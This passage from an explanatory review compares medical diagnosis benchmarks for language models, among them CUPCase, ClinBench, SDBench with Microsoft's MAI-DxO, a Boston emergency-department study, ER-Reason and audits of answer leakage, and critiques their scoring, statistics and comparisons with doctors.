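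For MedReaMM, three students also looked for subtler leaks, such as a caption that interprets the image or a photograph taken after the patient recovered. Wei and colleagues dropped a case if at least two students objected. The two physicians then checked that each remaining case matched the article and contained enough evidence for the diagnosis, and the case was removed if either objected. CUPCase has no check that its cases contain enough evidence. Their text still refers to figures that the tested models couldn't see, so some cases may be unsolvable from the text alone.

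Choosing the reference diagnosis can also go wrong, because a report often describes more than one disease. In CUPCase, GPT-4o-mini made this choice too. For one report, about a 48-year-old Thai woman, the reference diagnosis is lupus with kidney inflammation. GPT-4o answered balantidiasis, a parasitic infection, and was marked wrong. Her doctors had found the parasite in her urine three times, and the title of their report names the infection before lupus. GPT-4o had apparently named the disease that made the case worth publishing. Perets and colleagues had doctors examine only two of the model's errors, and this was one of them.

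MedReaMM allows for several diseases by giving each case one primary diagnosis and, where necessary, secondary ones. Its 625 cases have 1,042 diagnoses in total.

### Easy and hard wrong answers

CUPCase and ClinBench both use published case reports, but GPT-4o chose the right option for 87.9% of the CUPCase questions and only 37.4% of the ClinBench questions. The number of options explains part of the difference, since a random guess is right 25% of the time in CUPCase and about 12% in ClinBench. The quality of the wrong options probably explains much of the rest.

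For CUPCase, a program searched the official descriptions of 94,766 ICD codes for those closest in meaning to the reference diagnosis. It discarded the closest match, which was likely to be the correct disease, and used the next three as wrong options. For Gorlin syndrome, an inherited disorder that causes skin cancers, the wrong options were Kearns-Sayre syndrome of the right eye, goniosynechiae of the right eye and Hurler-Scheie syndrome. These conditions have little in common with Gorlin syndrome apart from the style of their names.

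The correct option also uses the article's wording, while the three wrong ones use the code book's. A model might therefore recognize the right answer by its style. Models with only seven or eight billion parameters scored 77–82%, which suggests that many of the questions are easy. Testing models on the options without the case would show how much the style helps.

ClinBench's wrong options are much better. The students took them from the article's own discussion of what else the patient might have had, adding some themselves if there were too few. GPT-5 then read the case and proposed the five diagnoses it found most plausible, and merged the two lists. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 52.6%, followed by GPT-5 with 51.5% and Claude Opus 4 with 46.3%. (Liu and colleagues write that even the most advanced models stay below 45%, which contradicts their own table.)

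This method may be unfair to GPT-5. Because GPT-5 wrote the incorrect answer options, they probably include the mistakes it tends to make. Another model's usual mistake may be missing from the options, which would prompt that model to reconsider. The one-point gap between the two leaders is therefore very weak evidence of which is better.

Removing the answer options makes responses harder to score. Perets and colleagues scored free-text answers with BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, and GPT-4o got 76.4 out of 100. But the deliberately wrong options in CUPCase average 68 to 70 on the same measure. When GPT-4o read only the first fifth of each report, it scored 67.7, which is no better than the average wrong option. Perets and colleagues count this as keeping 88.6% of its full-report score and see promise for early diagnosis.

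Wei and colleagues matched answers in two ways, by ICD code and by similarity of meaning with a strict threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro was again the best model. Its ten answers included the primary diagnosis in 68.0% of cases when matched by ICD code and 56.5% when matched by meaning. Its first answer was right in 51.5% and 43.5% of cases, respectively. The matching method changes the score by 8 to 12 points, more than the difference between many of the models.

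They also tried adding a sentence telling the models that the case was rare. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 included the primary diagnosis in its first five answers for 58.9% of 180 rare-disease cases, up from 52.2%. GPT-4.1 gained only about one point, and a small Qwen model got slightly worse. A model that recognises the style of a journal article may infer that the case is rare without being told. It would then be right to favour unusual diseases, but doing the same in an ordinary clinic would produce many false alarms.

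### Doctors inside and outside their specialty

Liu and colleagues also tested experienced physicians from five specialties. Each answered 50 questions from their own specialty and 50 from another. They could consult textbooks and medical literature but not AI.

| | Doctors | Gemini 2.5 Pro, same specialties |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialties, answered by their own specialists | 81% (72–90%) | 52% |
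| Five specialties, answered by outsiders | 20% (12–28%) | 48% |

The model's figures are for all the questions in those specialties, not just the 50 that a doctor answered. Apparently only one doctor took part for each specialty, so the individual figures are rough, but a difference of 60 points is far too large to be explained by which doctors took part.

Liu and colleagues conclude that specialists still do better in their own fields and that models do better across a broad range. The second conclusion depends on the study's design, because the doctors' overall average was 50.6% only as a result of half their questions coming from outside their own fields. In a hospital, a heart specialist who suspects a tumour of the jaw would refer the patient instead of looking it up.

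### SDBench

Microsoft's SDBench benchmark combines journal cases with the step-by-step design described in the previous section. Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe its first version in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), and *Science* published an expanded study in October 2026. The benchmark uses 304 consecutive cases, published between 2017 and 2025, from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s series of difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital.

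A run goes like this:

1. The model or doctor reads a summary of two or three sentences. In one case, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics haven't helped.
2. It can then ask questions, order tests by name or commit to a diagnosis.
3. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full article and answers each request. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results. If the article lacks a result, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the case, the approach MIRA's builders rejected.
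4. Once there is a diagnosis, a model judge rates it against the published one, with 4 out of 5 as the pass mark.
5. A program adds up what the tests would have cost.

A rating of 4 means the answer names the right disease and lacks only a detail that wouldn't change the treatment much. "Appendicitis" would probably qualify for the woman with the fish bone, since the surgeons would operate either way.

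Doctors checked both models. They reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and decided that none gave away the diagnosis. They also graded 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the judge on five. They thought it had graded four of those too strictly.

To price each test, a program matches it to an American billing code and looks up the price at one large health system. Any number of consecutive questions counts as one visit, which costs $300. The prices discourage ordering every test at once. They don't include pain, risk or days of waiting, and Nori and colleagues call them first-order approximations.

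Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests and one checks for errors. These are some of the 2025 results:

| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist doctors, on the 56 newest cases | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
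| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, a single panel raised accuracy by about three points, which wasn't statistically significant, but it saved a lot of money. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 named an antibiotic as the suspected cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser first, confirmed it with a blood test and spent $795 in total.

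The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models, with weaker models gaining more. The 2026 study tested newer models, of which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the study's data show that much of the system's improvement came from the underlying models.

### What reference works did for the doctors

The doctors in the 2025 version were at a clear disadvantage. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, and barred them from using search engines or any other outside source. The ban was reasonable, because they could otherwise have found the published article, but doctors in practice don't have to diagnose rare diseases from memory. The participants also averaged under 12 minutes per case, and may have had little motivation to spend more.

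EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that in the 2026 study, doctors without reference works scored 22%, close to the earlier 20%, and those with textbooks and online references scored 36%. MAI-DxO scored 83%, and a cheaper version scored 81%.

Reference works therefore raised the doctors' accuracy by 14 points, a relative increase of more than 50%. If some doctors found the original articles, the true benefit is smaller. The objection to the first study was fair, but the lack of reference works explains only a little under a quarter of the doctors' gap to MAI-DxO, which shrinks from 61 points to 47.

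Doctors tested on ClinBench had textbooks but still got only about a fifth of the questions outside their specialty right. Looking something up helps only if the doctor has some idea of what to look for, and specialists seem to do better largely because they recognise which disease to read about.

### The same method with emergency patients

The 2026 study added a second set of cases, from MIMIC-IV's emergency module. *SDBench*, the benchmark's public overview by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes them as de-identified hospital records closer in form to discharge summaries. These cases go through the same procedure as the journal cases. The overview has no details of how the builders chose the patients or which entry in the record supplied the reference diagnosis.

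On these patients, MAI-DxO scored 80%, about the same as on the journal cases. The doctors scored 47%, compared with 36% on the journal cases with reference works and 22% without. The system's lead over the doctors fell to 33 points.

Generalists understandably do better with the diseases they usually see. It is more surprising that MAI-DxO didn't score higher on patients who should have been easier to diagnose. One possible reason is that reference diagnoses from hospital records are less reliable. If one in ten were wrong, a system that was right 89% of the time would score about 80%. The same errors would lower the doctors' score by only about five points, because they had fewer correct answers. MAI-DxO's real lead would then be larger than 33 points.

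Another possible reason is that nobody edited these records to make them solvable. A journal's editors wouldn't publish a case without the finding needed to diagnose it, but a discharge summary can easily lack that finding. The gatekeeper would then have to invent more of the results, and an invented result can mislead a careful diagnostician.

The doctors' 47% is also far below the 78.1% that the specialists in the MIRA study scored on emergency patients from the same hospital. MIRA's narrower choice of patients and lenient marking may account for much of the gap. Neither figure is an estimate of how often Boston's doctors misdiagnose emergency patients.

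News reports on the study give different figures depending on the comparison they use. 박 (2026) reports in the Korean article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that the system was 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, which is the result for journal cases when doctors had no reference works. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that it was more than twice as accurate, in line with the comparison that allowed doctors to use them. IT之家 leads with 1.7 times, the result for emergency patients. The emergency result is probably the most relevant to ordinary care.

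Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who evaluate the patients independently. The study would use real patient encounters instead of simulated ones, but it would still depend on one Boston hospital.

### For and against hard published cases

The best reason to use journal cases is that their diagnoses are reliable. A reference diagnosis is much less likely to be wrong when specialists have discussed the case, a pathologist has examined the tissue and reviewers have read the report. If the diagnoses come from billing codes, a low score may reflect coding errors rather than the model's mistakes.

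Hard cases also separate strong models. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and found that the best and worst of them were 4.5 to 7 points apart on three exam-based benchmarks but 18.8 points apart on ClinBench. Hard cases won't keep this advantage, since MAI-DxO already gets 83% on SDBench's journal cases and the judge may have wrongly marked some of its other answers as errors. Models could also score higher because they memorised the articles, although MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended.

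However, a set of rare diseases doesn't measure how a model diagnoses people who have nothing unusual. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their journal patients is healthy or has a harmless condition, so they couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose a third of journal patients with long-lasting fever and weight loss have lymphoma, but only one in a hundred such patients at a family practice does. A model that always answers "lymphoma" would be right for 33% of the first group and 1% of the second. The emergency cases partly address this problem because their diseases are more typical.

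The tidy writing of case reports is a problem even when a gatekeeper releases the facts one at a time. The panel could learn about the hand sanitiser only because the article's author knew that it mattered and wrote it down. If the patient's doctors had never suspected it, it wouldn't be in the hospital record. A gatekeeper working from that record would have had to make up an answer to the panel's question, quite possibly a denial. Wei and colleagues also warn that routine records are noisier and less complete than case reports, and that some hints from the original authors probably survive their screening.

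The choice of doctors is the most disputed part of the comparison. 박 reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the study tested general practitioners and internists, although hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. Nori and colleagues had raised the same point in 2025, asking whether an AI system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. They argue that nobody can master every field in these cases, so a system with both breadth and depth is valuable.

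ClinBench's results suggest that specialists would have scored far higher than 36%. Its specialists averaged 81% in their own fields, but on different cases and with multiple-choice answers, so this doesn't show that they would match MAI-DxO. A fairer test would give each SDBench case to a doctor from the right specialty, though this would still favour the doctors slightly, because choosing the specialty already narrows down the diagnosis. In practice, a generalist has to make that choice, often with little information.

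The comparison with generalists is most relevant where there is no specialist to refer patients to, and Nori and colleagues expect remote and poorly equipped clinics to gain a great deal. Those clinics also lack many tests, whereas in SDBench a doctor or model can order any scan or biopsy and get the result at once. The scores therefore don't show how well MAI-DxO would do with only a stethoscope and a few blood tests, for a patient who can't travel.

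## Tests on unedited charts, with doctors reading the same charts

Most of the benchmarks described so far use records that were cut, masked or rewritten. Researchers can avoid most of that editing by copying the chart as it stood at a chosen moment in the patient's care, largely as the nurses and doctors wrote it. A model and some doctors each read this text and list possible diagnoses. Other doctors then compare the lists with what the patient turned out to have.

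The doctors and the model read the same text, so a badly written chart handicaps both. Because the charts are unedited, nobody has to decide in advance which findings matter. The researchers still choose the patients, the point in time where the text stops, and who sets the reference diagnosis.

### Seventy-six emergency patients in Boston

The best-known test is one of six experiments in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026). An earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the methods in more detail. The team randomly picked 80 patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center over two weeks and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The published analysis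 covers 76 of them. Patients were included whatever their illness, whereas SDBench, on which generalists scored about 20%, used rare journal cases.

The readers got text from three moments. The last column shows what the chart of the invented 82-year-old woman with a kidney infection might contain:

| Moment | Text from the chart | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Age, sex, complaint, nurse's note, presumptive diagnosis, urgency score, first vital signs | "82 F, by ambulance. Confused since yesterday, eating little. No fever." |
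| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | History, examination, laboratory results, imaging reports, the doctor's reasoning | "White cells in urine. Likely urinary infection, doubt stroke." |
| Admission | The admitting team's history, examination, assessment and plan | "Pyelonephritis, possible sepsis. Antibiotics, await cultures." |

Two experienced internists and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, each listed up to five diagnoses at each moment. Two other internists had set the reference diagnosis by independently reading the entire record, including follow-up visits, and settling their disagreements in person. The reference diagnosis therefore dates from after all the text that the models and the first two internists received.

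The same two internists, who co-wrote the study, also graded the lists from 0 (nothing close) to 5 (the exact diagnosis). A 4 or 5 counted as correct. They gave the same grade to only 54% of the lists (kappa 0.51) and settled the rest by discussion.

To hide whether a person or a model had written each list, a program extracted the disease names and a language model spelled out the abbreviations. An emergency doctor compared 100 results with the originals and found one error. The graders also guessed the source of each list, and mostly answered "can't tell". Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding worked, but one grader identified the source of 15.2% of the lists correctly and answered "can't tell" for 83.6%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, more than nine in ten of that grader's guesses were right. A bias in favour of either side could therefore have affected about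 one list in seven, though there is no evidence that it did.

These are the numbers of patients for whom each reader's list was correct, calculated from the published percentages:

| | Triage | After the emergency doctor's evaluation | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 51 (67.1%) | 55 (72.4%) | 62 (81.6%) |
| First doctor | 42 (55.3%) | 47 (61.8%) | 60 (78.9%) |
| Second doctor | 38 (50.0%) | 40 (52.6%) | 53 (69.7%) |

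### How much 76 patients can show

Another 76 patients from the same department would have given somewhat different scores. For a score *p* on *n* patients, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The 95% margin of error for o1's 67.1% at triage is 1.96 × √(0.671 × 0.329/76) = 0.106, so the interval runs from about 57% to 78%. The first doctor's interval runs from 44% to 66%. The researchers would have needed about 340 patients to narrow o1's margin to five points.

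The overlap between the two intervals doesn't show that the difference is due to chance, because both readers diagnosed the same patients. If the sample happened to include many people with obvious pneumonia, both scores went up, and comparing the readers patient by patient largely cancels out that effect. This paired comparison depends on the patients whom only one reader diagnosed correctly.

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the first doctor. That lead could come about in very different ways, as two invented breakdowns with the same totals show:

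| | They mostly miss the same patients | Their misses are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 39 | 28 |
| Only o1 right | 12 | 23 |
| Only the doctor right | 3 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 22 | 11 |
| 95% interval for o1's lead | 2 to 21 points | −4 to 27 points |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven if they were equally good | 3.5% | 19% |

Both columns have scores of 67.1% and 55.3%, but a 12 to 3 split is fairly good evidence that o1 was better, while a 23 to 14 split is weak evidence. A reader who has only the two percentages can't tell which split produced them.

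Brodeur and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which can account for readers having diagnosed the same patients. They found significant differences at the first two moments but not at admission, when o1 led the first doctor by two patients and the first doctor led the second by seven.

That gap between the doctors suggests that the results depend partly on which doctors were tested, and adding more patients wouldn't change that. Statistical tests can estimate how much the results would vary with other patients, but two doctors are far too few to estimate the variation between doctors. A third internist might have scored 45% at triage, or 70%. The study is good evidence that o1 did better than these two doctors when little information was available, but much weaker evidence that it would do better than doctors in general.

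### The treating team's conclusions in the chart

An unedited chart includes what the patient's own doctors thought. After the emergency doctor's evaluation, the readers saw that doctor's reasoning. At admission, they also saw the admitting team's assessment, which normally names a working diagnosis. In the invented woman's case, a reader could get full marks at admission by copying "pyelonephritis" from the plan.

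Letting o1 read the treating team's diagnoses is fair in a test of second opinions, because a doctor giving one also reads the first, but it makes o1's score of 81.6% hard to interpret. The comparison includes two models and two doctors but no list of diagnoses copied from the team's notes, which the graders could have marked in the same way. If that list had scored 85%, o1 would have done no better than the treating team, whereas a score of 65% would have meant that o1 corrected many of the team's mistakes.

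Triage is the cleaner test of diagnosis because the chart then contains little besides the complaint, the nurse's observations and at most a first guess. o1 led the two doctors there by 12 and 17 points. Some of its success probably comes from knowing which illnesses usually put similar patients in hospital. For a confused 82-year-old, a list of infection, dehydration, stroke, low sodium and a drug side effect will often include something close to the answer. Doctors rely on such knowledge too, so it is part of diagnostic skill, but using it isn't the same as working out what is wrong with a particular patient.

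In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, Adam Rodman, a senior author of the study and one of its two graders, says the big conclusion is that the model works with the messy data of an emergency department. The charts in this study were short, and Rodman thinks it unlikely that the model would have done so well with the record of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

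### Internists at an emergency doctor's task

Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, objects in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things) that the study tested no emergency doctors, although many headlines reported that AI had beaten them. The study tested internists, who have less practice than emergency doctors at diagnosing from a complaint and a set of vital signs. Panthagani points out that the internists fell behind o1 at the two stages emergency doctors normally handle and caught up at admission, which internists normally handle.

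That pattern fits the objection, but it would also appear if specialty made no difference, because by the time of admission the chart contained another team's diagnosis, which helps every reader and narrows the gap between them. Testing emergency doctors on the same 76 charts would show whether specialty matters.

*Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* (2026) compared five models with 15 junior emergency doctors on 154 real cases from a hospital in Hangzhou, China. The doctors named the main diagnosis correctly in 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o in 86.0% and DeepSeek-V3 in 90.0%. The cases fell within the doctors' specialty, but the doctors did not yet have much experience in it.

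Panthagani also objects to the task itself. An emergency doctor who sees a patient with chest pain first wants to know whether it could kill them, so a doctor limited to listing five diagnoses will favour a heart attack over heartburn, even when heartburn is more likely. If the patient does have heartburn, that sensible list may score zero. Panthagani would rather measure how often a model misses a deadly condition.

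Brodeur and colleagues measured something similar in another experiment, using 18 teaching cases with a set list of diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The median share that o1-preview included was 92%, which wasn't significantly higher than the share for GPT-4, senior doctors or doctors in training. Eighteen cases could easily be too few to detect a real difference. Still, the model's lead at triage is in naming the final diagnosis, and there is no matching evidence that it overlooks fewer emergencies.

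The researchers call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, since decisions in emergency departments are often about urgency, admission and immediate treatment. Older models did poorly at some of these. In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (2024), a doctor in training correctly predicted whether the hospital had admitted the patient in 83% of 1,000 emergency visits. GPT-4-turbo was correct in 43% to 58%, depending on the wording of its instructions, although it did better than the doctor at predicting whether the patient had received antibiotics (83% against 78%).

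In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield complains that nobody analysed where o1 fails, for instance with elderly patients or people who don't speak English. Such an analysis would be valuable, but 76 patients are too few for it. If o1 were right about 10 of 15 patients in some group, the margin of error would be 24 percentage points either way.

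### Seventy-three emergency cases

Vrdoljak, Boban and colleagues (2025) also tested models on real patients in emergency internal medicine. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) summarise the results in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*. The study was prospective, which normally means that researchers fix their plan before the patients arrive, so they can't choose cases by outcome. On 73 cases, o1's diagnostic accuracy was 97.3%, and the overall quality ratings of its answers did not differ significantly from the doctors'. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did worse, mainly in planning treatment.

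An accuracy of 97.3% means that o1 diagnosed 71 of the 73 cases correctly. An exact calculation puts its accuracy between about 90% and just under 100%, whereas the simple formula for the margin of error gives an impossible upper limit above 100%. The finding on quality is also imprecise, because a study of 73 cases can miss a moderate difference between the model and the doctors.

The same model got 67% to 82% in Boston. Chance can't explain a gap of that size, but fuller charts, more straightforward illnesses or more lenient marking could. The doctors' results on the same cases are therefore more informative than a model's percentage alone, because they give some idea of how hard the cases were.

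### ER-Reason

The Boston researchers can't release their charts for privacy reasons, so other teams can't rerun the test on newer models. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) offers approved researchers a much larger set of 25,174 de-identified notes on 3,437 patients of a large academic medical centre, from March 2022 to March 2024, including notes from each patient's previous hospital visit. The patients came in with 395 different complaints. Some went home from the emergency department, whereas everyone in the Boston study was ill enough to be admitted.

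In one part of the benchmark, a model reads the notes and makes the decisions that arise during a visit. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the best of eight models at most of these tasks, got these results:

| Decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| Urgency on a five-point scale | 62.5% |
| Final diagnosis, exact ICD code | 39.9% |
| Final diagnosis, one of 530 broader categories | 45.1% |
| Where the patient goes next, from ten options | 71.5% |

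Mehandru and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that every model gets the diagnosis wrong more than half the time under realistic conditions. The model gave one answer, which had to match a billing code or its category, whereas o1 in the Boston study could give five, and doctors accepted an answer that was very close. No doctor attempted Mehandru's task, so it is unclear whether 45% is a poor score.

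Mehandru and colleagues also combined the stages, and report that GPT-5.2 got both the destination and the diagnosis right for 87.4% of 2,258 seriously ill patients, or about 1,970. But it got the diagnostic category right for only 43% of visits in the whole dataset, or about 1,720. They must therefore have used a looser definition of a correct diagnosis for the combined score, perhaps whether it was of a kind that usually leads to admission. The combined score for less ill patients was only 37.0%. The two combined scores suggest that the model would admit too many people, which Mehandru and colleagues also conclude.

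#### Scoring changes of mind

The other part of ER-Reason tests how a model revises its diagnoses as it receives new evidence, using a method from medical education called script concordance. An emergency doctor turned each of 194 real charts into a short case with three to five possible diagnoses. After each new finding, the model rates how the finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), and ranks the possible diagnoses again. Two emergency doctors rated the same steps independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

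For the invented 82-year-old, a step might be white cells in the urine, with a kidney infection as the diagnosis to reconsider. If the doctors answer +2 and the model +1, the penalty is a quarter of a point. If the model answers −2, the penalty is a full point. The score is a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

When the average penalty is 0.10 and the penalty expected by chance is 0.30, κ is 0.67. Seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.69, and the small model Phi-4 scored 0.54.

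Mehandru and colleagues sensibly expect a model to agree with doctors at least as well as doctors agree with each other. The two doctors gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time, but their final rankings had a correlation of 0.77. All the models fell short of this, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.63 between their final rankings and the doctors' consensus.

This result does not necessarily contradict the Boston one, because the two studies measure different things. In Boston, the lists had to match what the patient turned out to have, while in this part of ER-Reason they have to match what emergency doctors think the evidence implies. A model that disagrees with the doctors loses points in ER-Reason even if it is right, whereas in Boston it would gain points for being right. ER-Reason's score is therefore evidence that models weigh findings differently from doctors, but not that they weigh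 them worse.

The researchers then gave the models the doctors' written explanations. With the explanation for the current step, GPT-5.2 Thinking ranked the correct diagnosis first in 85.6% of cases, up from 70.1%. Adding the explanations for all earlier steps raised this to 88.1%. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models have the medical knowledge but struggle to structure their reasoning. However, some of the gain probably comes from explanations that reveal part of the answer. One sample explanation ends by calling pulmonary embolism "the least likely diagnosis", and the researchers acknowledge that the explanations may help by directing attention to the relevant disease.

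Most models also did better when the evidence came in steps than when they got it all at once. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 61.9% when given everything at once, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 14 points higher with steps than without. Models do worse in replays such as Hager's, where they have to request the evidence themselves, so the difficulty there may lie more in choosing tests than in handling results one after another. A doctor had already picked the findings and candidate diagnoses in these 194 cases, however, so they aren't unedited charts.

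### Rare blood diseases

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 158 Chinese-language admission records from West China Hospital in Chengdu, covering nine rare blood diseases. Their only edit was to delete every statement of a diagnosis, including those in imaging and pathology reports. They kept the descriptions of what the scans and tissue samples showed. The hospital had never published the records, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on them.

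Seven models each listed ten diagnoses per patient, and did so five times. The best, o1-preview, included the right disease in 70.3% of cases, plus or minus about seven points. Repeating the question often produced a different list. GPT-4o was the least stable, with an average overlap of 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. If that figure compares pairs of answers, two lists of ten shared only two or three diagnoses. When a benchmark asks once per patient, its scores therefore depend partly on chance variation in the model's answers, as well as on which patients were chosen.

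All the models did poorly on four diseases, including Castleman disease (a disorder of the lymph nodes) and AL amyloidosis, in which an abnormal protein builds up in the organs. These patients' records contained fewer words that point to the disease, and medical journals have published less about all four than about most of the diseases that the models diagnosed well. Such words can still point to the diagnosis in an edited chart, because a doctor who suspects a rare disease looks for its typical signs and writes them down, and those notes remain after the disease's name is deleted.

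The admitting doctors' own diagnoses were completely right or in the right direction for 94 of the 158 patients (59.5%). Yu and colleagues reasonably decline to compare this with the models' accuracy, because doctors rarely list ten possibilities and they write cautiously. One doctor recorded "left scapular lesion under investigation" although the note showed that he or she was considering the correct disease. Oddly, Yu and colleagues still conclude that the models' accuracy is similar to that of human physicians. A safer finding is that models and doctors tended to struggle with the same patients, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.65. Such overlap makes a paired comparison more precise.

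#### What the lists did to doctors

In the second half of the study, 28 doctors diagnosed five of these cases each. They answered first from the record alone, again after reading o1's ten suggestions, and a third time after reading its reasoning. Recently trained doctors and specialists from other fields improved significantly after reading the suggestions, but blood specialists, who had started much higher, did not. Reading the reasoning added no significant benefit for any group.

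No group of doctors took a second look without the model's help, so some of the improvement could come from thinking about the case twice. The third answer is evidence against that explanation, since looking again with more material changed little. In earlier randomised trials cited by Mehandru and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 didn't diagnose better than doctors with their usual resources. A list of suggestions may help most when the answer is a disease the doctor would not have considered.

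Yu and colleagues also warn that wrong lists mislead doctors. The odds that a doctor failed to improve were 46 times as high when the right disease wasn't on the list, though the 95% interval was wide, from 6 to 5,868, because there was little data. A large ratio would be expected even if nobody was misled, since a list without the answer can hardly help anyone find it. The calculation also groups doctors who stayed the same with doctors who got worse, and only the second group suffered harm. Counting how many correct first answers turned into wrong ones would measure the danger directly.

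### What the chart leaves out

The readers in all these studies worked from text. Brodeur and colleagues point out that doctors also use what they hear and see, such as how distressed a patient is, and that existing models are more limited with such information. The chart included imaging reports but not the images, so a radiologist had already interpreted them. As in the MIRA study, the missing cues probably disadvantaged the doctors more than the model.

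A chart also lacks whatever the treating team didn't write down. Suppose the 82-year-old's daughter mentions that her mother fell last week, and the emergency doctor, already thinking of an infection, leaves it out. Anyone reading the chart then won't know about the fall, which is a reason to suspect bleeding around the brain. If she is bleeding but her doctors never scan her head, the internists who set the reference diagnosis can't discover it either, since they rely on the same record. A model that answers "urinary infection" gets full marks, and the omission doesn't show up in the results.

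Somebody has to question the patient separately to find such gaps. *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* prospectively compared the histories captured by the model and by emergency doctors, along with their diagnoses, proposed tests and admission decisions, for 32 adults. With that sample size, any percentage has a margin of error of up to 17 points.

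## Audits and experiments that alter the cases

Researchers have difficulty studying what doctors leave out of a chart because nobody knows what is missing. They can more easily change one thing in a finished case and test the same model again. If a model's accuracy falls from 60% to 40% when researchers delete the laboratory results, it was relying on them in at least a fifth of the cases. Such experiments can also test whether a case reveals the diagnosis and whether the model had already learned the case from its training data.

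### Clues that remain after the name is gone

Benchmark builders usually look for answer leakage by searching for the name of the disease. *VeriDx* (2026) uses a language model to check whether the patient's first presentation directly states the confirmed diagnosis, and deletes the phrase if it does. *MMRareBench* (2026), a benchmark of rare-disease case reports, removes titles, abstracts and conclusions, replaces the diagnosis and its known synonyms with a marker, and blanks out the captions. An automatic check for leaks and technical faults then discards about 30% of the questions.

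A search for names misses indirect clues. In the record of the invented 82-year-old woman with a kidney infection, they might look like this:

| Kind of clue | Example |
|---|---|
| Related term | "Treated for urosepsis" |
| Drug | "Received ceftriaxone in the ED" |
| Procedure | "Stent placed in left ureter" |
| Choice of test | "Kidney ultrasound ordered" |
| Selected symptom | "No burning on urination, some flank pain" |

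The last kind is the hardest to remove because the sentence is true and belongs in the patient's history. But a doctor who still suspected a stroke might not have included that sentence.

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much such text helps. They prepared four versions of the same 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV and had four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. These are the average results:

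| Text the models read | Correct | Correct after deleting diagnosis terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and chief complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Arrival text: sex, triage record, allergies, past illnesses, family history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary of the time before hospital, written by a language model | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| Discharge summary up to the physical examination | 45.3% | 41.7% |

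The models scored 14 points higher with the benchmark-style summary, and 20 points higher with the discharge history, than with the arrival text. Deleting the diagnosis terms lowered every score but left these gaps almost unchanged. The summaries used had already passed a leak check, which rejected 34.6% of candidate summaries for stating the diagnosis.

Zhu and colleagues trained a simple word-counting program to predict the diagnosis from the summaries, to find out which words matter. When they deleted words about diagnoses, tests, treatments, the hospital course or the history, one class at a time, its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. With all five classes deleted, it was right in 49.9% of cases, compared with 35.8% when it had only the complaint. It relied heavily on words such as "melena" (black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut) and "flatus", which doctors write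 about when they suspect a blocked bowel.

In these summaries, drugs and procedures matter less than the choice of symptoms, but they may matter more elsewhere. Between 42% and 47% of the discharge histories list a procedure the patient had, and Zhu and colleagues cite an audit of rare-disease cases that found models inferring the diagnosis from the treatment. Hager and colleagues took only the history of present illness from each summary, so their cases probably name fewer procedures.

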